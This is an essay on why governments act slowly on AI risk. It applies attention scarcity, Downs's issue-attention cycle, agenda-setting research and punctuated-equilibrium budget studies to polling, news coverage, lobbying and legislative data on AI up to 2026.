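# Issue-attention cycles and competing priorities as limits on acting on AI risk

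## Attention as a scarce resource in politics

AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Research on how problems reach governments suggests that voters, journalists and officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so a danger that most people acknowledge may wait years for a serious response. Governments may therefore be slow to act on AI risk even if they understand it, though many people who worry about it assume that understanding would be enough.

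American opinion in the autumn of 2026 seems at first sight to fit that second explanation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Yet hardly anyone mentions AI when asked to name the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which has long tracked answers to that question, has a category for the advancement of computers and technology. In September 2026, 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category, while 31% named an economic problem. People could name more than one problem (the answers add up to 133%), so AI could register without coming first. Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may have been counted under unemployment instead, but that category was also at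 1%.

### Simon on information and attention

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits and attention to lettuce. When there are a great many rabbits, lettuce runs short, and someone has to decide which rabbits get what is left. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from the essay.

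Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the reader rather than the writer or publisher, and invited friends to work out what their daily newspaper cost them once they counted the hours they spent reading it. Simon concluded that a new office or computer system eases the load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it sends out. By this reasoning, an advisory body that sends a minister long reports on AI leaves the minister with less time than before, unless it also takes over reading that the minister would otherwise have done. If Simon was right, supplying more information to remedy ignorance uses up some of the attention that is in short supply.

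Simon's essay was about organisations in general, and it does not by itself show which problems lose out when attention runs short. In the panel discussion that followed, Simon said that people had always coped with fast talkers by using rules such as never signing anything in front of a salesman, which give them time to find the hole in the argument. A legislature that puts off a decision on AI while companies and campaigners press opposite cases may be doing something similar, so delay alone is poor evidence that lawmakers have failed to notice a problem.

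### Three agendas

In agenda-setting research, an agenda is the short list of problems that a group is dealing with at a given time. The communication scholar Maxwell McCombs stresses in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the word does not imply a hidden plan. Researchers usually distinguish three agendas and measure each differently.

The media agenda is the set of problems that news organisations cover most, and researchers measure it by counting stories and noting how prominently editors place them. The public agenda is the set of problems on people's minds, usually measured by Gallup's "most important problem" question. To measure the government agenda, researchers need some record of what officials spend their time on. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies how disease outbreaks have affected attention in the United States since 1995. It measures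 media attention by counting *New York Times* stories that named a disease such as Ebola or COVID-19 in the headline or opening paragraph, and congressional attention by counting entries in the *Congressional Record*, the running account of what members say on the floor. The congressional count is a rough measure, since a member can give a speech about a problem and never vote on it.

The best-known finding about how these agendas affect each other comes from Chapel Hill, North Carolina. During the 1968 presidential election, McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters there to name the most important issues, and compared their answers with the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, television news and magazines available to them. The voters' ranking of issues closely matched the media's. McCombs and Shaw concluded that readers learn from the news how much importance to attach to an issue,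 as well as facts about it, and that the media may set a campaign's agenda this way.

More than 300 studies have followed. Most report a correlation of at least +0.50 between the media's ranking of issues and the public's, where +1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In Buenos Aires in 1997, the correlation rose from +0.43 in September to +0.80 as an October election approached. Correlation alone cannot establish that the media influence the public. Editors may follow their readers, and a jump in prices will put inflation on the front page and into people's worries at the same time. The case for media influence therefore rests on laboratory experiments and studies that followed the same people over time. According to McCombs, both support it.

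The news media's influence on public priorities has limits. American news organisations covered the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal relentlessly, but most of the public did not judge the president's performance by it. McCombs explains such failures by what psychologists call the need for orientation, which is strong when a subject seems relevant to people and they feel unsure about it. The correlation between voters' priorities and those of television news was only +0.05 among voters with a low need for orientation, but +0.55 among those with a high need. For newspapers, the correlations were +0.29 and +0.68. Few people can feel sure about AI, so on this theory the effect of heavy AI coverage would depend mostly on whether people think the subject affects their own lives.

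An issue needs more than public concern to reach the government's agenda. In *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, a chapter written with Christopher Bosso, Guber (2012) distinguishes conditions from problems. Scientists can measure the build-up of carbon dioxide, and citizens can agree that it is bad, while everyone still treats it as a fact of life. It becomes a political problem when people agree that it deserves attention, that a solution exists and, above all, that government should provide the solution. The Quinnipiac answers suggest that most Americans already see dealing with AI as government's job. There is much less agreement, even among specialists, on whether a workable solution exists.

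### Concern, salience and action

People who discuss AI politics often conflate concern, salience and policy action. Concern is how worried people say they are about a problem when asked about it directly. Salience is how high they rank it against all other problems. Policy action is what a government does about it. A dangerous road crossing outside a school shows how much the three can differ.

Nearly all the parents in a town may say, when asked, that they are concerned about a road crossing with no traffic lights. But if they name rents or the closure of the clinic as the town's biggest problem, the crossing has low salience, and the council may leave it alone for years. A road engineer with a maintenance budget might still install lights there without anyone having campaigned for them. Alternatively, a car might injure a child and two hundred people might turn up to the next council meeting,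 yet the lights might not be installed because the council and the county cannot agree who should pay. Salience makes action more likely in many cases, but a government can act without it and can fail to act when it is high.

Environmental policy has followed a similar course on a larger scale. Guber and Bosso argue that Americans sincerely worry about the environment, but that the economy consistently tops their list of most important problems and the environment tends to rise on it only briefly, after a dramatic event.

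The usual measure of salience counts only the problems that people name unprompted as most important, though. Only 3% of Americans named healthcare in Gallup's September 2026 figures. A month later, healthcare was among the leading priorities of voters in the congressional elections, along with the economy and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A problem that few people name unprompted can still affect how they vote, so the 1% for technology shows little more than that AI is seldom at the front of people's minds.

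### Focusing events and policy windows

The accident in the crossing example is a focusing event, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition, which DeLeo and colleagues adopt. Under Birkland's definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or reveal possible harm to an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it almost simultaneously. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a given disaster will attract.

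A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a law can pass. Focusing events can open such windows. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 also received enormous coverage, but Guber and Bosso found no effect on American energy policy. Public debate centred on making BP clean up and pay, and fears about oil prices during a weak economy also discouraged policy change. Within a year the government had allowed deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico again. Even a severe accident, then, may not produce a law. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades, often with the problem unsolved. Birkland's work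 allows for a better outcome than Downs expected, since a law passed during the surge can remain in force after interest fades.

Some harms develop gradually rather than as a single event. COVID-19 filled the news and the *Congressional Record*, yet DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it built up over weeks, spread everywhere and did not surprise experts. People learn of such dangers mainly through indicators, meaning case counts and other statistics that accumulate until someone in authority reacts. AI could cause either kind of harm. A cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals would be a potential focusing event. A slow handover of decisions to systems that nobody can properly check probably would not, and officials would have to notice it from indicators.

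### What acting on AI risk could mean

The measures governments could take on AI risk differ greatly in how much political time they need, meaning both the hours of ministers, legislators and senior officials and the number of years those people must keep returning to the subject. People arguing over whether governments are "acting on AI risk" often treat action as one thing.

A reporting duty is among the measures that need the least political attention. It requires companies to tell an agency about serious incidents, or about the tests they run on new models. A legislature can create one in a single bill and leave most of the later work to the companies. Audits need more attention, because someone has to write the standard that auditors check against, decide who may do the checking and settle what happens to a company that fails. A licensing system, under which a company may not train or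 release certain models without permission, needs a regulator with technical staff and the legal power to refuse. It also needs a legislature willing to fund the regulator every year and defend it when a large company complains.

Limits on training go further. A government might cap the computing power that developers use for a single model, or halt work on the most capable systems for a time. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of Americans said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Such limits impose large and immediate costs on a handful of firms, which have strong reason to fight them, and any threshold written into law will need revision as the technology changes. A treaty is even harder to achieve, because policy windows have to be open in several countries at once, for example in both Washington and Beijing. The governments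 also have to agree on how to check one another's compliance and then win approval at home.

Brief attention might therefore be enough for a reporting duty but far from enough for a licensing system. The 86% who support independent safety standards have not chosen between the two, and their support is little indication of how long they would want their representatives to spend on either.

The dispute is over whether ignorance, scarce attention or something else holds these measures back. If ignorance is the main obstacle, governments should do more as politicians and voters come to understand AI better, whatever else is in the news. If scarce attention is the obstacle, action should depend on how crowded the agenda is, and should stall when a war or a recession arrives even if people are as worried about AI as before. Other obstacles, such as lobbying by companies that would bear the costs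 or honest disagreement about which measure would work, could keep a government from passing anything even if it understood the danger and gave it plenty of time.

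## The issue-attention cycle and the record of AI since 2022

If scarce attention limits action on AI risk, how long people stay interested after noticing the problem matters a great deal. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) asked how long Americans would keep caring about pollution, which had become a leading concern within a few years although the environment had changed much more slowly. He argued that public alarm depends less on how bad conditions are than on the issue-attention cycle, which has five stages that vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

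### Downs's five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad social condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested. He gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

Downs called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes people suddenly aware of the problem. They are alarmed but confident that society can solve it fairly quickly if it tries hard enough. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of treating most obstacles to progress as external to the structure of society, and therefore removable without reordering society.

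In the third stage, people gradually learn what solving the problem would require. It would take money, and millions of people would often have to give something up because the problem results from arrangements that benefit them. For example, cars cause smog and traffic jams, but Americans kept buying them to get around. Technology can sometimes remove a harm without taking much away from anyone, and Downs thought Americans assumed at first that it could do this for nearly every problem.

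Interest declines in the fourth stage. Some people become discouraged when they see how hard and costly a solution would be. Others feel threatened by the subject and push it out of their minds, and still others get bored. Downs thought most people feel some mixture of the three. By then another problem has usually entered the stage of alarmed discovery, and it draws more attention because it is newer.

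In the long last stage, the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. This stage differs from the pre-problem stage because the government may have set up new institutions and programmes while interest was high, and Downs held that these almost always persist. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still running when Downs wrote, although poverty had faded as a public issue. It had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. Still, Downs concluded that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than those the public has never discovered.

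### How well AI risk fits the cycle

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. Those problems generally share three characteristics to some degree, and AI risk has some of them more strongly than others.

The first is that a minority suffers from the problem much more than the majority does. Downs estimated that this minority is usually less than 15% of the population, so most people have little in their own lives to remind them of the problem. Many present harms from AI fit this description. For example, victims of fake sexual images and people misidentified by facial recognition are a small share of the public. A catastrophe would not fit, because it could reach nearly everyone. But nobody suffers from a catastrophe before it happens, so people have even less to remind them of it than they have of poverty. AI could hold public attention if it put enough people out of work.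 Americans name economic problems in Gallup's surveys year after year, presumably because most households feel them.

Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering also significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. In Downs's example, car owners and the highway lobby benefited from a rule against spending fuel taxes on public transport. AI fits this condition well. Companies and investors would lose money if governments limited the training of new systems, and many people like using the products. In *Generative Influence*, the American consumer group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Some of them presumably represent campaigners, or businesses that merely use AI, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

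The third characteristic is that the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being so. Americans paid attention to the causes of urban riots while television showed riots every night, and paid much less once the riots ended or the media covered them less intensively. AI fits this characteristic badly, since companies keep releasing systems that do things people have never seen a machine do. But excitement about what AI can do may not carry over to its risks. A chatbot that composes a song makes a better news story than the question of who should audit a company's safety tests.

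Downs expected interest in the environment to last longer than interest in most problems, as the conservative blog Power Line noted. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, considers whether people can blame a problem on a small group of "villains". A handful of large companies build the most capable AI systems, so the public has an obvious group to blame, which may help keep AI risk in the news.

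AI also doesn't fit Downs's order of events well. In his account, alarm comes with enthusiasm about society's ability to solve the problem. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the enthusiasm was for the technology itself. Downs also thought that conditions have usually improved by the time the public notices a problem. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, so the possible harm has grown while the public was paying attention. Even if people lose interest in AI risk as it stands today, they may have to pay attention again because the risk has changed.

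### Fifty years of federal reorganisations

Downs relied on his impressions rather than measurements of attention. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea by counting changes in the structure of the US federal government. They used the government's official manual to record 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982. An event could be the founding of a new organisation, its replacement by another with a similar purpose (which they called succession), or its abolition without a replacement. They preferred this measure to spending because somebody has to decide to create or close an agency, whereas a budget can grow without any political interest, for example when more people qualify for a benefit.

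Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, but some peaks were much sharper than others. The 1970s accounted for 67% of all changes to environmental organisations, while the busiest decade for natural resources accounted for only 29% of changes in that area. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, when the Roosevelt administration was trying to revive the economy. Defence peaked in the 1940s, no area peaked in the 1950s, welfare and transport peaked in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice peaked in the 1970s.

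Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem, which covered twelve of their policy areas. Government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public salience in seven areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in social welfare. This is reasonable evidence that officials respond to public attention, sometimes slowly. It shows little about the shape of Downs's cycle, which could run from discovery to boredom within a single decade, and Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that counting by decades made their findings tentative.

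Their results support Downs's claim that a problem does not return to obscurity after its peak. In the areas where they could make the comparison, reorganisation was on average 66% more frequent after the peak decade than before it. Their uneven grouping of years may explain part of the difference, since their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve.

Downs wrote as though agencies persist after public attention peaks, but Peters and Hogwood found that governments often replace them. In commerce, these replacements, or "successions", made up 38% of all organisational changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. One reason they gave is that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and later have to fix them. Congress replaced the Office of Economic Opportunity, Downs's own example, with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in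 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched, outlived both.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people learn the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. The order matters for AI. If a law comes first, an agency will have a budget by the time enthusiasm fades, and its staff and the people who depend on it can defend it. If the costs become clear first, legislators may lose interest before they pass anything.

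Some of the measures that governments took during the first wave of interest in AI have lasted better than others. Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American presidential directives on AI did not last as well. A new administration rescinded earlier ones in January 2025, according to the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). A president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress, so Downs's confidence in lasting institutions is better founded for agencies and programmes that are based on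 an act of Congress.

### Criticisms of the cycle

Researchers have faulted Downs for not explaining what drives the cycle, ignoring how people define an issue and overlooking competition between issues. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) sets out these criticisms and tries to fill the gaps. The criticism about competition is a little unfair, since Downs did say that a newer problem usually displaces the old one, though he did not examine how.

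Nisbet and Huge put more weight on where officials make decisions. While regulators and scientific advisers handle a technology, few groups take part, the arguments are technical, and journalists write little about it. If the dispute moves to Congress or the White House, more groups join in, the language becomes more dramatic, and political reporters take over from science and business reporters. Politicians eventually agree on a temporary solution and hand the details back to regulators, and coverage drops. News coverage may therefore fall because an agency has started work on the problem, even if nobody has lost interest in it.

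They tested this account on coverage of plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. In 2000, campaigners found that taco shells sold in the United States contained StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Food companies recalled millions of boxes. Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but remained modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories. The news also broke during a very close presidential race. Public concern stayed minimal, and the rules changed little, if at all. Attention to a technology can evidently peak without bringing it near the top of the national agenda.

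Nisbet and Huge also point out that nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides all received favourable coverage early on, and that governments used this period to set up arrangements that helped the industries grow. Opponents later broke up those arrangements by persuading people that the products were dangerous. Enthusiastic attention can also produce institutions that outlast it, although Downs wrote as if attention were always alarm. For AI, these institutions might include subsidies or laws that protect developers.

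Other critics doubt that interest has to fall. According to a university course blog, *a linear approach to issue attention* (2013), the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone describe a more linear path for tobacco and vaccines. On this path, social disapproval, research into the danger and attacks on the industry can lead to a mass movement and extensive government action. The blogger wonders whether Downs's cycle only begins with the mass movement. For tobacco, at least, campaigners and officials clearly kept up the pressure for decades.

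Interest can also return after it has faded. *Changing Homeland Security*, an article about American policy after the London bombings of July 2005, describes terrorism as a problem that had almost reached the last stage when the attacks returned it to the second. This description is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in Downs's theory. If every revival counts as a return to the second stage, hardly any record of attention could contradict the theory. Downs gave no figures for how far or how soon interest should fall, so people can fit the five stages to almost any rise and fall in attention.

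### News coverage of AI

Interest in AI had already risen and dipped before ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research, including Dennis Nguyen's study of mostly American news articles from the 2010s onwards. Nguyen found that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks such as surveillance or biased data, and that mentions of risk declined in 2020 and 2021. The paper also reviews a study by Lu Xian and colleagues of news about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), which found spikes in coverage that coincided with major breakthroughs and policy debates. Attention has therefore come in several short peaks, each of which faded to some extent, rather than in a single wave.

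One peak in attention followed a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in the development of large language models. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, much of the media coverage after the letter was about long-term risks and the fear of human extinction. Over a longer period this was a minor theme. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language online news articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these effects into six categories. Risks to society came first, and existential risk came fifth, ahead only of environmental risk. The sample excluded most of the articles they had found, because of paywalls and missing pages. A ranking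 for the whole period also does not show how quickly talk of extinction subsided after the spring of 2023.

The tone of the coverage does not match Downs's stage of alarmed discovery very well either. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, all published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were less negative about AI than about other subjects, with an estimated 33% chance of being negative compared with 41%. North American journalists drew cautionary lessons from AI more often than journalists elsewhere, but the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally negative tone of North American coverage. Language models classified the articles, so the exact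 figures deserve some caution.

Bruinsma and colleagues also looked at who was leading the debate in Sweden. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023, and found 74 that were really about AI. Three readers judged whether each piece argued mainly about a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity) or no risk at all. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, and those about short-term risk rose most. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14. Eleven pieces were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of these without outside co-authors, while politicians and academic computer scientists wrote none. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11.

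Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate, which is unusual in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally shaped opinion. For long-term risk, the pattern resembles Downs's pre-problem stage, when hardly anyone but a few experts is alarmed. The sample is small, however, and newspaper editors decide whose articles to print. Swedish politicians may also have had less reason to write because the European Union was drafting the main AI law.

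These news datasets all end by October 2024, so they don't show whether coverage has fallen since. Researchers can track internet searches week by week, but searches are a poor guide to interest in AI risk, because most people who search for a chatbot by name probably just want to use it.

### Legislatures and lobbyists

Lawmakers' attention is easier to follow over several years. The figures below come from both editions of the Stanford chapter and from Public Citizen's analysis of lobbying disclosures. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

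| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries (Stanford HAI) | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI-related laws passed by US states (Stanford HAI to 2024, Stanford HAI for 2025) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal lobbyists who worked on AI (Public Citizen) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |

The longer trends are also upward. Mentions of AI in legislatures grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. The G20 countries passed no national laws on AI in 2016 and 11 in 2025.

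None of the yearly counts in the table fell, though growth has slowed. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. State laws more than doubled in 2024 and then rose by about 15%. This could be the start of a plateau, or it may just be harder to keep doubling a large number. The only drop in the lobbying figures came before ChatGPT, when the total fell from 1,311 in 2020 to 1,269 in 2021. Every year since 2022 has been well above both. Yearly totals can hide lulls within a year, so they can't show whether each quiet spell was busier than the one before. Any lulls were too short or too shallow to bring a year's total below the previous year's.

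Evidence for 2026 is patchier. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a register updated monthly, covered 67 countries by late April 2026 and includes inquiries and working groups as well as legislation. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Min, describes a roundtable that same month at which members of a congressional subcommittee each aired anxieties about the technology. Legislators had not lost interest, but the register does not show how much time they spent on AI.

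Much of this attention had little to do with preventing large-scale harm. Industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% to 37% between 2017 and 2025, making companies the largest group, while universities' share fell to 15%. Stanford's survey of state legislation includes a Utah law that makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI and a Montana law that protects people's right to use computing power without undue government restriction. The federal government moved towards deregulation in 2025, while the numbers of hearing witnesses and lobbyists were still high. Downs expected people to lose interest when they realized what a solution would cost. American officials seem to have decided that strict rules would cost too much, but to have kept paying close attention to AI, with more interest in promoting it.

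The record also departs from Downs's order of events, in which the public becomes alarmed and then puts pressure on politicians. Legislators' interest in AI has been growing for years, yet almost no Americans named technology as the country's most important problem in September 2026. AI risk may still be in the pre-problem stage for most voters. If so, the absence of a decline since 2022 is weak evidence against Downs, because the surge in public alarm that should precede a decline hasn't happened yet.

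### Whether a steady supply of news prevents a decline

Many people expect AI to escape the boredom that Downs described because AI companies release new systems every few months, whereas riots and oil spills end. Xian and colleagues found that news coverage spiked with each breakthrough or policy debate, which supports this view. The yearly counts from legislatures also support it, since they have kept rising for longer than one would expect of a passing fashion.

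Plant biotechnology gives reason to doubt that new products are enough to hold public attention. Companies kept developing new crops throughout the period that Nisbet and Huge studied, but most Americans took no notice. New products probably hold attention only if they affect people directly or cause a political fight. AI is more likely to do both because so many people use it at work or at home.

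A more serious difficulty is that "AI" covers many problems. At the April 2026 roundtable, one member of Congress worried about federal employees putting sensitive government data into chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images with someone's likeness, and a third feared that a model with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force. Interest in any one of these could rise and fade within months while total discussion of AI kept growing. A new model may even push last month's worry out of the news. More discussion of AI is therefore little help to someone who wants a licensing system for the most capable models, unless legislators keep returning to the risk that licensing is meant to address.

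## Why governments can deal with only a few problems at once

Legislators can keep returning to one AI risk only if they have time for it, and other business takes up most of their time. Downs explained why the public loses interest in a problem. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments neglect even problems that people still care about because thousands of people in a government can study a problem, but very few can make a major decision about it.

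### Many specialists, few decision-makers

Specialists run most policy most of the time. One community of officials, committee members and interest groups handles air safety, another handles farm subsidies, and hundreds of such communities can work at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call this parallel processing, a term they take from Herbert Simon. Congress and the president deal with major issues serially, one or a few at a time, because every major issue needs the attention of the same people.

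Specialists usually change policy in small steps, bargaining with one another and adjusting last year's rules while few outsiders take an interest. Larger changes tend to come when an issue reaches Congress and the president, often because opponents of the existing policy have changed how people think about it. Journalists start to follow the issue, and politicians who had left it to experts want to rewrite the rules. After they move on, the new rules usually stay in place and specialists go back to making small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of years with little change followed by abrupt change "punctuated equilibrium", a term they took from palaeontology.

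American crime policy followed this pattern in the 1960s. The federal government had previously played a modest part in fighting crime. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the most important problem and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together. Crime was also rising, and Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which kind of attention came first or did most to cause the change. They also warn that reaching the top of the agenda doesn't guarantee reform, because opponents often weaken reforms when decisions are made.

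### Why the response comes late and then overshoots

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) applies Simon's point about information to American policymakers, who get far more of it from agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and academics than they can read, so some of it goes unused. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) uses the case of Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq to show how a vivid sign of trouble can suddenly make old information matter. Before photographs from the prison were published, there was plenty of information about problems there, but policymakers treated the abuse of prisoners as irrelevant to the occupation.

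Meanwhile, neglected problems get worse. Leaders who spend a year on tax fairness may not notice that public health services are deteriorating. By the time they turn to public health, it needs major repairs, and while they work on those, problems build up in the management of public lands. Jones and Baumgartner add that the pressure needed to get a response depends on how crowded the agenda is. Officials could therefore receive the same warning about AI in two different years, believe it equally both times, and act on it only in the quieter year.

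Jones and Baumgartner express the argument as a relation between the strength of a signal, S, and the size of the response, R. If acting took no effort, a government would respond in proportion to the signal, and R = bS, where b is a constant. If acting took a fixed amount of effort, C, the relation would be R = bS − C. Weak signals would get no response, and the response to stronger ones would grow in a straight line. They think real politics is less orderly, because opponents can block action while a signal is weak but may join the winning side once it is strong. In one simulation, they represent this with R = bS³. If b is 1, a signal of 0.5 gets a response of only 0.125, while a signal of 2 gets a response of 8. They chose the cube arbitrarily, and any curve that starts nearly flat and then rises steeply would illustrate the same point.

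Even people who want governments to act don't always welcome an overreaction. Jones and Baumgartner cite the American attack on Iraq over alleged weapons of mass destruction as an overreaction to ambiguous signals. A legislature that ignored AI risk for years and then passed a sweeping law within weeks of an incident might regulate the wrong thing.

### Evidence from federal budgets

If governments adjusted policy in proportion to many separate pressures, yearly changes in spending should follow a normal curve, the bell shape that results from adding up many independent influences. Jones and Baumgartner tested this using yearly percentage changes, corrected for inflation, in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Typical programmes grew by about 4% a year. They found a great many tiny changes, fewer moderate ones than a normal curve would have, and more very large ones. Other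 researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

Kurtosis is a measure of this shape. It is 3 for a normal curve and higher when there are more extreme values. To see what might raise it, Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators of trouble, none of which followed a normal curve. When they weighted all five equally, the combined result was almost normal, with a kurtosis of 2.94. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. Decision-makers who fixate on one sign of trouble could therefore produce the pattern in the budgets.

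A second simulation was closer to how governments work over time. It responded only partly to any signal below a threshold and carried the rest over to the next period. A signal in the opposite direction could cancel what was carried over, as when a problem subsides. Over a million periods, this simulation also produced many small changes and some very large ones. The pattern was still less extreme than in the real budgets, probably because the simulation left out bandwagon effects and the limits of human attention.

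The budget figures are strong evidence that governments do not adjust smoothly, but much weaker evidence that scarce attention is the reason. In *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, Desmarais (2019) asks what researchers can learn from the distribution of policy changes. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* points out that the usual inference assumes that the pressures on government follow a normal curve with a constant spread. Suppose instead that changes in need typically vary by 2% in nine years out of ten, and by 20% in the remaining year. A government that ignored nothing and responded in exact proportion every year would still produce a distribution with a kurtosis of about 25. Combining 60 categories could have a similar effect if some are much more volatile than others.

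A pattern of long delays followed by large changes does not show whether scarce attention or institutional obstacles caused it. In the United States, a major law usually needs the agreement of both chambers and the president, and this requirement also causes such a pattern. An AI bill may stall because nobody has time for it, or because a determined minority of senators can block it. Another essay in the collection by Baumgartner and colleagues compares the public's priorities with what different parts of the government did. It concludes that most of the differences between those parts depend on how hard their rules make it to act. A committee can hold a hearing on AI fairly easily, so the rise in the number of witnesses since 2017 would be expected whether or not a major law was on the way.

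The budget evidence suggests that long inaction on a problem is normal and can end abruptly, so several years without a major AI law are a poor guide to what will happen the next year. The evidence doesn't indicate which problem governments will act on next, or whether it will be AI.

### Competition for a limited number of places

Problems compete for attention not only from leaders but also in the media and other places where people discuss public issues, which *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) calls public arenas. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, meaning that it has room for only so many problems at a time. The arenas are linked, so a problem that succeeds in one is more likely to succeed in another. But a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, so its promoters redefine it in successive waves. Campaigners on AI might present it as a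 threat to jobs one year and to national security the next. This could keep AI in the news while drawing attention away from the risk that originally worried them.

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) expressed the idea of limited capacity as an equation. Zhu noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable television had added channels without increasing the audience's capacity to care about problems. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, they named at most four or five on average. People also tend to put problems that affect them directly ahead of other people's, so a recession reduces concern about events abroad.

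In Zhu's model, the public's attention to a problem changes through recruitment and defection. Coverage of the problem recruits people who had been more concerned about something else, while coverage of other problems draws away people who had been concerned about this one. With a single rival issue, the equation is

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

where P is the share of people who name the problem as most important, Q is the share who name its rival, and M and N are the amounts of news coverage of each. The values on the right come from the previous period, and b and c measure how readily people switch.

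Suppose that everybody names either AI or something else, and that people switch equally readily in both directions. The equation then implies that public attention stops changing when P equals M/(M + N), which is AI's share of all the news. If AI gets 5 stories out of 100, attention settles at 5%. If editors double their coverage of AI and of everything else, it stays at 5%. A large increase in the number of articles about AI may therefore do little for its salience in a busy year. This example leaves out the fact that people can find a problem important without reading about it in the news.

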